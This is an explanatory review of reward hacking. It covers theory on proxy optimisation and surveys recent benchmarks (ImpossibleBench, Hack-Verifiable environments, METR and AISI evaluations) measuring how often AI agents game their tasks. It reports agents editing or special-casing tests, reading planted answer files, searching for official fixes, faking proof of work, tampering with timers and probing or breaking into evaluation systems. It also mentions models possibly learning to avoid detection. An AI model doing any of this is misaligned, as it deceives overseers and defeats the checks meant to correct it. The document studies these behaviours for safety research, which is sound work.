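| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises in every row of the table, while the total value rises at first and then falls below its starting value. Someone who checked the system partway through would have seen both figures improving.

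In this example the loss stops at 14.1, because pushing diversity below zero frees no more resources. In the general model, lowering an attribute always frees something for the others, however bad things already are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under this condition, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy of this kind eventually pushes total value below any given level.

The theorem has two main conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typically true when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources. At least one attribute omitted from the proxy must also be able to fall very low. The theorem assumes that the robot optimises the proxy completely, so it describes the end of the process and doesn't predict when outcomes start to get worse. It doesn't show that an incomplete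 proxy does harm early on, or that an omitted attribute suffers if lowering it wouldn't help the robot raise the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute fixed. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but this is hard to do when the omitted attributes are many and nobody has written them down. The second is for people to keep replacing the proxy, each time choosing the attributes that matter most in the current state. Value then rises for a while, as long as the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in.

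That second result is theoretical support for watching an agent and correcting it. But the people in the model can see the whole state of the world, including the attributes they left out of the proxy, whereas a record of revenue and engagement would not have shown a change in diversity.

### Can a proxy be safe under any amount of optimisation?

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy is safe to optimise to any degree. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

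They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms and cleans them.

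Even this proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen nine times in ten, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.9 on the proxy but 1.8 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the better robot lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This follows because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If these frequencies can vary in every direction, two such sums that never rank two policies in opposite orders must increase in the same direction. Ruling out policies with a low proxy score doesn't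 remove this constraint, because the frequencies can still vary in every direction among the remaining policies.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. For a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, but neural networks are not trained by choosing from a short list of policies.

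The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all policies, but it does not show that every proxy will be hacked in practice. The definition counts any disagreement, even a harmless one. In the random-cleaning example, the robot that maximises the proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom, which is a fairly good result. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, and they say that a dishwashing agent is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, however badly its proxy would rank that policy. How much harm a particular proxy does has to be measured.

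### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied this failure in 2022. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and measured the gold score as optimisation progressed.

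They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. They measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted the gold score R with these formulas:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α determines the early gain and β the later loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance, or four times the KL divergence. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score started to fall.

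Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping early, though they thought this might depend on their settings. They attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart can't produce it.

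Gao and colleagues' experiment used GPT-3 models, and its finding that larger language models didn't overoptimise more rests on two sizes. The gold model's scores were correct by definition, so the experiment left out human judges' mistakes, such as when people mistook a hovering hand for a grasping one. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy.

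*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curve to methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of the features the models exploited.

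Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can optimise with a given amount of data. They modelled the problem as choosing among normally distributed candidates, as in the best-of-1,000 example, but with only M comparisons to go on. They proved that the gain can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers has a KL divergence of about 5.9, so the first limit is √(2 × 5.9), or about 3.4 standard deviations. A judge who saw the true values would come close to this, at 3.2. The second limit is what the data can support. Optimising beyond it can't raise the best achievable gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

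They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain rose roughly in line with the square root of log M, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxies, they couldn't distinguish this from growth in line with log M, but both fitted the data far better than growth in line with M.

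Either way, returns to data diminish quickly. Under the square-root law, collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model. Their judge was again a reward model, so nobody has yet confirmed the law with human preferences.

### Good enough, if optimisation stays within limits

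All of these curves rise before they fall, so a proxy may still be useful if designers can limit how far it is optimised. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a definition of reward hacking on this view. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earned. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in a proof and notes that the definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

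One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with a shorter commute. When the proxy was optimised, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp, so the designers could not have learned from the correlation what would happen if cars did.

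Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true improvement over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The proxy and true gains are both measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions has moved from that of the base policy. If r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, then at χ² = 1 the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. At χ² = 4, the lower bound falls to (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so an improvement is no longer guaranteed.

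They therefore propose a penalty based on χ² instead of the usual KL penalty. The two differ greatly for rare, extreme behaviour. The policy that produced an enormous error one time in 1,000 has a KL divergence of about 0.01 but a χ² of about 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations that an agent and the base policy reach, not just the actions they choose in each one. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent's actions looked similar to the base policy's because it gave only slightly less insulin at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent. They expect the comparisons to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

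They tested the penalty in five environments. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, and in the glucose simulation it prioritised the cost of insulin. The chatbot's proxy was a small reward model, and a larger one supplied the true reward. In the tomato garden, the robot could stand in a sprinkler, where every plant looked watered. The table gives the true reward, and higher is better.

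| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The agent did worse than the base policy in all five environments without a penalty and better in all five with one, which is good evidence that a flawed proxy can still be useful. In traffic and glucose control, the penalised agent achieved more than 80 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward produced. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only about 11 percent, presumably because the best policies there were far from the base policy.

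The method needs a base policy that is already acceptable and a penalty of the right strength. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best strength they tried in each environment, which they could identify because they had the true reward. Their formula for the strength depends on r, which designers without the true reward can only estimate from cases that someone has judged.

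## How often do current AI agents game their tasks?

The classic cases can't show how often agents game their tasks. Since 2025 several groups have measured this by giving language-model agents a fixed set of tasks and checking every run, and their results vary widely. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) ran four current models on two existing tests of reward hacking. The models gamed between 78 and 100 percent of the tasks in ImpossibleBench but at most 2 percent in EvilGenie. A rate therefore means little unless we know what the testers asked for and what they counted as gaming.

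### What agents do

Suppose an agent has to write a function that checks whether a number is prime, and one of the tests wrongly expects 7 not to be prime. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes four ways agents pass such tests. Some edit the test, even when the instructions forbid it. Others add a line to the function that gives the wrong answer only for 7. An agent can also return an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with, or count the calls to the function and change its answer when the faulty test runs. The last three methods don't change the test file, so an instruction not to modify the tests doesn't cover them.

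Models differ in how they cheat. On one set of tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their cheating runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods at least 14 percent of the time.

An agent can also look for the answer. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents in cybersecurity tests searched the internet for solutions and probed the evaluation software to see whether it would reveal them. Research tasks are often scored by a measurement, which an agent can tamper with. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 case from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, in which models such as o3 replaced the function that reads the clock, which gave the scoring program false times.

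Finally, an agent can claim work it hasn't done. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about a later METR report, mentions an agent that made a fake screenshot as proof of its work.

### When cheating is the only way to pass

Zhong and colleagues built ImpossibleBench from two existing sets of coding tasks, LiveCodeBench, which has short algorithm problems, and SWE-bench, which has repairs to real software with many files. They used a language model to make the tests conflict with the written instructions, either by changing the expected answer in one test or by adding a second test that contradicts the first. The agent is supposed to follow the instructions when they conflict with the tests, so every pass counts as cheating and nobody has to judge the transcript. For SWE-bench, they also ran the known correct repair and an empty one against the altered tests,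 and dropped any task that either passed.

GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and 54 percent of those with a contradictory pair of tests. It passed only 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered test.

Those figures come from prompts that Zhong and colleagues had tuned to discourage cheating. With other wordings, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks ranged from 1 to 92 percent. The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible on these tasks, so an agent that special-cased a test was obeying half of the request. But another prompt didn't tell the agent to pass the tests, and both GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 percent of the time. The strictest prompt, which told the agent to stop and explain any flawed test, lowered GPT-5's rate to 1 percent but o3's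 only to 33 percent.

The procedure also had agents retry after a failed submission, up to ten times. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore came from a setup with no way to give up. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

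None of these rates applies directly to everyday coding, because most real tasks can be solved. But unsolvable tasks do occur by accident. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task so that no agent could solve it. The model being tested tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by writing code and running it on an outside internet service. The attempt set off a security alert, but it failed and did no damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went further and broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

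### When the answer is within reach

Another approach is to leave the task solvable but plant a shortcut. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with text games such as Wordle. They gave the agent a small mock file system where it could list, read and write files. In single-player games, they planted a file with the solution, or game code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, the agent could read its opponent's instructions, or write to a file that the opponent would see every turn.

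The wrapper handles every action the agent takes. For each planted trick, a short function returns 1 if the action triggers that trick and 0 if not, so the count doesn't depend on how anyone reads a transcript.

Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games, with five runs per game and three matches per run. Averaged over the four tricks, the share of runs with a hack ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Some models' rates varied widely between tricks. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of runs but opened the solution file in only 10 percent. GPT-5.4-mini exploited the planted bug in 40 percent of runs and used none of the other three tricks. Only five games had a planted bug, giving about 25 runs per model, so a single run changes a model's bug rate by about four percentage points.

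*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the same method to 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. A script adds a folder named "admin" that holds the reference solution and the tests, and a file watcher logs every read or write. Roth and colleagues ran five models under five sets of instructions, for 2,225 runs in all. They gave these instructions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, among others:

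| Added instruction | Runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol hacked |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| Avoid any vulnerability that allows an unintended solution | 15.9% |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 5.7% |
| Do not access files with the solution or tests | 0% |
| Do not read the admin folder | 0% |

Roth and colleagues consider the second row the most realistic, because designers can tell an agent not to hack but usually don't know which loophole to name. With that general warning, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked in 59.8 percent of runs, up from 47.7 percent without it. It still hacked in 16.3 percent of runs when the prompt named the folder and forbade reading it.

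Opening a file isn't always clearly gaming, because the folder's README says what the files are for but doesn't tell agents to leave them alone. In one run without added instructions, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, matched its program to them, disclosed this in its final report, and offered to redo the work without the file. The watcher counts that run the same as one where the agent copied without saying so. Other runs are easier to judge. In one, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents but ran the solution script, reasoning that running a file might be allowed because it isn't reading.

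Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because the watcher detects only the planted tricks. That holds only if every opened file counts as a hack, and the no-instruction rates in particular probably include some agents that were just looking around.

Agents also search for existing answers even when none are available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (November 2026) gave nine coding models 20 repair tasks from three large open-source projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. He blocked the network and removed every later version of the code from the project's history. Nearly every model still searched for the official repair at least once. Agents typically began with an honest attempt, then searched the project's history for later changes, then its raw storage for deleted ones, and then the whole disk.

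Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this behavior, so his experiment shows that it is widespread but doesn't measure how common it is on ordinary work. Some of the commands in his most serious category also have innocent uses. They include queries to the Arch Linux package manager, and one of the 20 tasks is to repair an Arch Linux package. Gui believes that models learned the behavior in training environments that leaked the answer. Models from different companies used similar sequences of commands, which fits that explanation, but he didn't compare models trained with and without such leaks.

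### How many tasks can be gamed

Ordinary tests have no deliberately planted shortcuts, so agents can game only the tasks whose checks are flawed. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) searched for such tasks among 1,860 from five public benchmarks of command-line work. Agents were instructed to look for ways to pass the checking program without solving the task as intended. They made more than 40,000 attempts, which a language model classified, leaving 395 suspect tasks. A second, more thorough round of attacks confirmed that 331 of these could be gamed, about 18 percent of the original set.

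In the second round, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made 6,289 attempts, of which 3,632 were successful exploits. That 58 percent doesn't show how often agents cheat on their own, because these agents were told to cheat, on tasks that had already been exploited. *Terminal Wrench* measures the share of tasks that can be exploited. Its figure of 18 percent is likely to be an underestimate, since agents may have missed some exploits.

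The most common exploit, used in 2,243 attempts, was a program that passed every test but did nothing useful. In other attempts, the agent read the answer key or replaced parts of the operating system that the checker relied on. Despite the instruction to cheat, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 of its 2,462 attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 38 of 2,163. Bercovich and colleagues also used the exploits to test whether a language model could detect them.

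### Gaming in tests of capability

METR's and AISI's figures come closest to a natural rate of cheating on difficult work, because neither organisation asks agents to cheat. Both are trying to find out what the agents can do, and would much prefer that they didn't cheat.

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It collected 44 incidents in which agents exceeded their task or deceived people, from public reports and the companies' private disclosures. The collection has the same limits as Krakovna's list. But *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that in METR's own tests, 16 percent of the successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to complete the work or appear to have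 done so. METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

In June 2026, cheating disrupted one of METR's main measurements, the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving the agent more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

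To see why cheating matters so much here, imagine ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. An agent solves three honestly, passes four by cheating and fails three. If the cheats count as failures, its success rate is 30 percent, so its horizon is below 20 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is above 20 hours. If METR throws the cheats out, three successes remain in six runs and the horizon is 20 hours. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice made a far greater difference:

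| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Discarding these runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The usual rule isn't obviously fair either, since an agent that cheats might have solved the task honestly if the loophole had been closed. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

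AISI's post of July 2026 covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Because the tasks require hacking, AISI counts as cheating only actions that are outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid, such as attacking a machine that isn't the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives 475 runs per model, which means GPT-5.4 cheated in about 67 runs and Claude Mythos Preview in about 37.

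### Why the rates differ

Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the planted solution in 7.2 percent of its runs in the text games and planted files in 47.7 percent of its runs on the command-line tasks, although the temptation was much the same in both. The two percentages have different denominators.

| Measurement | What counts as gaming | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | All impossible tasks | GPT-5: 1% to 92% |
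| Roth and colleagues, text games | Using a planted trick at least once in three games | All runs | 8.5% to 28.5%, averaged by model |
| Roth and colleagues, command-line tasks | Opening the planted files | All runs | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0% to 34.5% |
| AISI | Actions out of scope or against the rules | All runs | GPT-5.4: 14.1% |
| METR | Hacking the evaluation or otherwise cheating | Successful runs on the hardest tasks | 16% |

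METR's 16 percent is the share of successes achieved by cheating. If an agent attempts 100 hard tasks, solves 21 honestly, passes 4 by cheating and fails the other 75, then 4 of its 25 successes, or 16 percent, are cheats, but it cheated successfully in only 4 percent of its runs. AISI counts attempts, so its figure includes failed break-ins. In the text games, a run counts as hacked if the agent hacks any of its three games, so an agent with an independent 10 percent chance of hacking each game would have a rate of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

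Agents tended to game harder tasks more often in almost every experiment. Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and two puzzles harder by adding disks or extra shuffling. Hack rates rose with difficulty for most models. They found the same tendency on the command-line tasks, and Gui found it in his repairs. A test made of easy tasks will therefore underestimate how often agents game hard ones.

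More attempts also give an agent more chances to find a shortcut. In ImpossibleBench, allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent. In ten-game Wordle runs, agents often needed several games to discover the solution file and then almost always used it again. They remembered the earlier games, so they may have reused the file because they knew where it was, though Roth and colleagues call the behavior addictive. On the command-line tasks, by contrast, the folder was in plain view and agents didn't have to get stuck before finding it. Half of the first hacks on those tasks came in the first quarter of the run.

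Instructions reduced gaming in most of these experiments but did not reliably end it. In the text games, telling an agent that it would be replaced if it lost made hardly any difference, and Claude and Gemini models even hacked less when told this.

The measured rate also depends on who or what labels the runs. A file watcher makes few mistakes about whether an agent opened a file, but someone has to choose which files to watch beforehand. AISI used a language model to read each run, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cheating that people had found. AISI still expects to have missed some cases, so it treats its rates as lower bounds.

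### Do newer models game less?

On ImpossibleBench in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's models improved less, and across all the companies the more capable models tended to cheat more. In the text games, GPT-5.4 averaged 8.5 percent, against 16 percent for o3 and 23.3 percent for GPT-5-Codex. GPT-5.4 never opened the planted solution, which o3 did in 29.1 percent of runs and GPT-5-Codex in 23.6 percent. It read its opponent's instructions in only 2.9 percent of runs, against 26.5 percent for GPT-5-Codex. However, it exploited the planted bug in 28 percent of runs.

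METR's experience suggests the opposite. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software. Its estimates may also have become more sensitive to whether cheating counts as failure. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* puts GPT-5.4 at 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 hours if it doesn't, though this is an AI-generated news item and so weak evidence. By those figures, not counting cheating as failure roughly doubles GPT-5.4's estimate, whereas it raises GPT-5.6 Sol's more than twentyfold.

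Roth and colleagues (2026) measured cheating rates of 78 to 100 percent on ImpossibleBench, higher than any GPT-5 reached there under the 2025 default prompts. The difference is not good evidence of a rise, because the two groups did not use the same prompt and tasks, and prompt wording alone could account for a difference that large. The number of attempts can also vary between studies. *Truthgate* (2026), which reuses the LiveCodeBench tasks to study what deters cheating, allows three submissions, while Zhong and colleagues describe up to ten.

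AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating among its five models, and concluded that the details of training affect cheating more than capability does. The rest of the evidence fits that conclusion better than it fits a general rise or fall in cheating. Judging by the GPT-5.4 figures, a developer can apparently train a model out of some tricks while leaving others largely in place.

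Even a fall in the measured rate would be hard to interpret. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR wrote that it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misbehavior, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

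## In what sense is gaming unpredictable?

Before switching on the cleaning robot, its designers could have tried to predict whether it would game the dirt counter, which trick it would use, and how much damage the trick would do. People who call gaming unpredictable don't always say which of these they mean, and the evidence differs for each.

It is often reasonable to expect an agent to find something to exploit, since nearly every proxy is hackable under the strict definition of Skalse and colleagues. Whether an agent finds the flaw depends on how capable it is, and three researchers set out to measure this relationship in 2022.

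### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote that people had often observed reward hacking but not yet studied it systematically. They used four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars on a busy road, deciding how strict social distancing should be during a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Laidlaw and colleagues later reused the first three to test their penalty.

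The nine flawed proxies for these tasks had three kinds of flaw. Some included the right goals but weighted them incorrectly, such as a pandemic reward that gave too little weight to health. Others substituted a similar measure for the intended one, such as average speed instead of commuting time. One traffic proxy was too narrow because it measured speed only near the point where cars merge.

They then varied the agents' capability in four ways. They changed the size of the neural networks and the number of training steps. They changed how coarsely they rounded the cars' accelerations, which affected how precisely the agent could act. In the simulated pandemic, they changed how many people took random tests, which affected how much the agent knew about infections.

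More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. The true reward fell under five of the nine proxies, and in four of those five it dropped abruptly once capability passed a threshold. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions because the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively.

The clearest example is the blocked on-ramp. A small network let its car merge onto the highway, while a larger one stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten slow to 80 kilometres an hour, so the average speed is 80. If it stops, nine cars travel at 100 and one at zero, so the average is 90. The proxy, average speed, is therefore higher when the car stops, even though its driver is stuck on the ramp. A plausible reason for the abrupt change is that hesitating before merging gains little, since the car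 still slows everyone down when it merges.

Testing only the small networks would have given no warning. The harm was also hard to predict from the flaws themselves. Only the proxy that ignored the political cost of pandemic restrictions led to the abrupt drop, even though giving too little weight to health sounds like the worse flaw.

We can't tell from these results how common abrupt drops are, because Pan and colleagues chose the nine proxies themselves. They also compared separate agents of different sizes, and a drop between two sizes might look more gradual if they had tested more sizes in between.

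Pan and colleagues then tried to detect the bad agents automatically. Each detector compared an unknown policy with a trusted policy of moderate ability, and judged whether the unknown one was aberrant by measuring how far their choices of action differed. A detector's score was the chance that it would rank a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, which is 50 percent for guesswork. The scores ranged from 45 to 89 percent, depending on the task and the detector. One difficulty is that a policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better. Pan and colleagues concluded that we should continue to expect surprises.

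### Does gaming start suddenly?

In later studies that followed single models through training, the onset of gaming often looks more gradual. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced six kinds of hacking in models scored by a rubric grader. Exploitation grew gradually enough that the paper gives each onset as a range of training steps. Onset times also differed widely between the biases the models learned to exploit.

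Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models on an incomplete set of tests with three known ways to cheat. By the end of training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated in 8 percent of attempts, one with 7 billion in 48 percent, and one with 14 billion in 65 percent. They call this pattern threshold-like, but three model sizes are too few to distinguish a sharp threshold from a steep rise.

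They also looked for an early warning of cheating. At regular points in training, they showed the 14-billion-parameter model a fixed set of programs that passed the faulty tests without solving the problem. They asked it whether each program was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and what trick might explain the difference. About 40 steps before the model began to cheat persistently, it gave clear answers to all three questions for 35 percent of the programs. Some versions of the model answered these questions well while cheating in under 5 percent of attempts. Twenty steps later, they cheated in 37 percent.

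A developer who looked only at the cheating rate would have missed that warning. But Beigi and colleagues needed examples of cheating before they could ask about them, and they call the 35 percent mark descriptive, not a fixed alarm level. Their method can warn that a model is about to use a known kind of trick, but they haven't shown that it works for a trick nobody has thought of.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast the onset of hacking before training began. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. A model could exploit their coding problems in two known ways, by writing its own test function or by hard-coding the answers to a few visible examples. Across 325 training runs, a model that cheated more at the start did not always reach onset sooner, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different times.

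For each problem, Deng and colleagues' simulator stores the probabilities that the model will solve it, cheat, or do something else. At each step it draws a batch of simulated attempts and adjusts the probabilities, including those for other problems, because a model that earns reward for cheating on one problem may cheat on the next. They fitted these adjustments to ten runs of a small model, then used them to forecast when cheating would typically begin under eight training recipes for a model nearly seven times larger. The forecasts were off by 11.3 percent on average, while estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5 percent because individual runs vary so much.

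Deng and colleagues used the simulator's forecasts to choose four orders in which to present the problems. In real training, these delayed the onset of cheating by 96.6 percent on average compared with four ordinary orders. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to cheating sooner than many of the alternatives did.

So the timing of gaming is more predictable than the 2022 results suggested, at least when developers know the loophole, can detect its use, and have already watched similar runs. It is harder to tell from a model's early behaviour which strategy will dominate. In the environment with visible examples, many of the early programs that passed the examples were genuine but incorrect attempts, and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate.

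### Why designers miss exploits

Designers can close most of the exploits they foresee before training. The exploits that remain are therefore mostly ones they did not foresee, so reported exploits will seem surprising even if designers foresee many others. Designers sometimes leave a known loophole open because a stricter check would also reject honest work.

The AI safety entry *unforeseen maximum* distinguishes the options a programmer is thinking of from the options the AI will consider. The AI can consider more options without being cleverer than the programmer. The 325 runs in *SimHack* produced 19.3 million attempts, or about 59,000 each. Suppose a model happens on an exploit once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who reads 100 attempts has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it, but a run of 59,000 attempts has a 99.7 percent chance of producing it at least once. Training can then make the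 exploit more common. This also helps explain why Deng and colleagues found that cheating could take over sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem.

The same entry adds that an unforeseen option may not show up during development, because the system has fewer options then. Tests have a similar limit, since they cover only the situations that someone thought of. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the training of a language model that works in teams of up to nine copies. One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The designers knew that agents might store the right outputs for the practice programs, so they graded each compiler again on copies of those programs with different variable names and spacing.

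One agent ran an existing compiler on the practice programs and stored the results in a table. The agent looked up each program by its structure, ignoring names and spacing, so it matched all 518 altered copies. It scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. The designers had foreseen the general trick but not this version of it. When they also changed the structure of the programs, for example by adding redundant brackets, the table failed on 98.6 percent of them.

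Closing one exploit can also make another the best available. Some of the repair tasks in *Avalon-M1* left the official solution in the project's version history. After Zarov and colleagues removed it, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code or the official change from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Beigi and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately. When they blocked two of their three known exploits, the third soon accounted for 85 to 91 percent of all cheating.

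### Predicting the win but not the moves

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes an older argument that we can predict what a strong agent will achieve without predicting what it will do. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves to build a player better than themselves, but they could still be confident that it would win.

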